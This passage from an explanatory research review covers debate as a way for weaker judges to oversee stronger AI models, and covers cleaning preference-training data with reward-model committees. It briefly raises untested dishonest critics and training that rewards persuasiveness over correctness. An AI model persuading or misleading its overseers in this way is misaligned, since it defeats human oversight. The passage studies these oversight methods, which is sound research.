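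A weaker judge is meant to supervise stronger models that people can't fully trust, including the critic. No critic in these experiments had instructions to mislead the judge, so the experiments don't test how a weak judge would cope with a dishonest critic. A commenter on the June account objected that the method was "a scaffolded grader" and not adversarial debate, and Elasky and colleagues agreed that it was not adversarial.

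The gain, measured mainly by macro F1, also depends on the baseline. For the larger Qwen pairing, debate led consultancy by 14.0 points. The lead fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt alone, and to 3.3 when only the judge changed, from the 35B model to the 122B. With both changes, it was 1.9 points and no longer significant. Debate's scores hardly changed, but consultancy's rose as the judge became better at classifying solutions without a critic.

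The June account added maths problems. With gpt-oss as the judge, debate scored 0.746 and consultancy scored 0.682, but the judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution. Debate avoided the harm caused by a one-sided defence, but it did not improve on showing the judge the solution alone.

### What is left for rebuttals

Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the three successful pairings, adding the later speeches left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged and did not significantly affect accuracy. The later speeches roughly doubled the tokens per problem for the larger Qwen pairing, from 30,600 to 60,300. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant effect when they cut their debates from three rounds to one.

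Later speeches can fix few mistakes under this protocol. The generator's reply can help if the critic has wrongly objected to a good solution, but that happened with only 0.8% to 3.5% of solutions in the successful pairings. Critics more often approved bad solutions, in 7% to 20% of cases. A critic that has agreed can't change its position later, so the judge then hears both models defend the same mistake.

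A reply doesn't always correct a false objection either. In one puzzle, a critic misread a 6 in the generator's grid as a 7. The generator quoted the row correctly, but the critic repeated its claim. Back-and-forth argument might still help in training, for instance by teaching critics to find better objections, but Elasky and colleagues did not test that.

The results also don't show that the critic has to oppose to be useful. It was free to agree, and it helped most when it checked solutions more accurately than the judge. On code, giving the judge two independent advisers, each with its own solution and defence, still did worse than debate. A vote over several verdicts from the same judge would more directly test the effect of the extra computation, but the baselines did not include one.

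### Cleaning preference data

Many training datasets contain pairs of responses and record which one an annotator preferred, rather than marking answers as right or wrong. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning such data, none of which uses debate. They cleaned four datasets with each method, trained Llama3-8B on the results, and scored the trained model's responses with a separate reward model, which is trained to predict which responses people prefer.

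In one method, GPT-4o scored both responses, and the label counted as wrong if the rejected response scored higher. Another used a committee of six public reward models and counted a label as wrong if at least four of them preferred the rejected response. A stricter version required all six to agree. Yeh and Li then either removed the suspect pairs or flipped their labels. These are the trained models' average scores, where higher is better:

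| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Majority of six, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| All six, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| All six, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
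| Keep complex prompts, ignore labels | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing the pairs that a majority of the committee rejected gave the best score on every dataset. Yeh and Li repeated the test with four other base models, and across all five models this method beat no cleaning in 15 of 20 combinations of dataset and model. Removing pairs based on a single GPT-4o judgement raised the score on three datasets and lowered it on the fourth.

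Yeh and Li attribute the committee's lead over GPT-4o to its diversity. They argue that when both responses in a pair are harmful, GPT-4o keeps the pair about half the time, whereas a committee's votes tend to be mixed, so the pair is more likely to be removed. But a three-to-three split keeps the pair. If six models voted at random, at least four would reject the label only 34% of the time, so the committee would remove fewer of these pairs than GPT-4o does. The committee also consisted of specialised reward models, so its lead may reflect better judges rather than the number of them.

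Removing suspect pairs gave a higher score than flipping them in 16 of 20 comparisons. Nahum and colleagues found the opposite for class labels at high confidence. The difference makes sense because an item usually has a correct class, but a pair of responses may contain no good answer, and flipping the label keeps such a pair in the dataset. Yeh and Li examined 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had rejected and found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question.

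Label quality doesn't easily explain some of the scores. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the pairs that all six models rejected cut the score from 6.32 to 3.27, while removing those pairs plus others raised it to 8.48. Such a large reversal suggests that the result of a single training run can vary a lot. Keeping only the most complex prompts, without checking any labels, also improved the score on three datasets, so a higher score doesn't prove that the training labels were more accurate.

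### From better labels to better models

Neither Yeh and Li nor Elasky and colleagues showed that more accurate labels from debate lead to a better model. Yeh and Li found that models trained on some of the cleaned datasets scored higher, but without an answer key for the preference labels, they couldn't tell how many wrong labels each method had caught or how many correct ones it had removed. Elasky and colleagues had an answer key and could measure both kinds of error, but they didn't train a model on the labels.

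The evidence is stronger for class labels, since a smaller model improved when trained on labels that Nahum and colleagues had corrected. The closest work on debate is by Srivastava and colleagues, who trained small models on the answers that debaters had settled on, but did not use a judge weaker than the debaters. According to Elasky and Nakasako, as of February 2026 nobody had published work that used reinforcement learning to train language models to debate before a weaker judge.

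Training would also put pressure on the judge, because a model can earn rewards by being convincing as well as by being right. Experiments have imitated this pressure by generating several arguments and keeping the most persuasive. Khan and colleagues found that this selection made judges of debates more accurate, but Kenton and colleagues found no substantial effect. In Elasky and Nakasako's tests on grid puzzles, choosing the best of four speeches improved debate by 0.4 to 7.5 points, though debate overtook consultancy in only one condition (80.1% to 75.0%). Training can also change the solutions themselves, which this kind of selection can't do.
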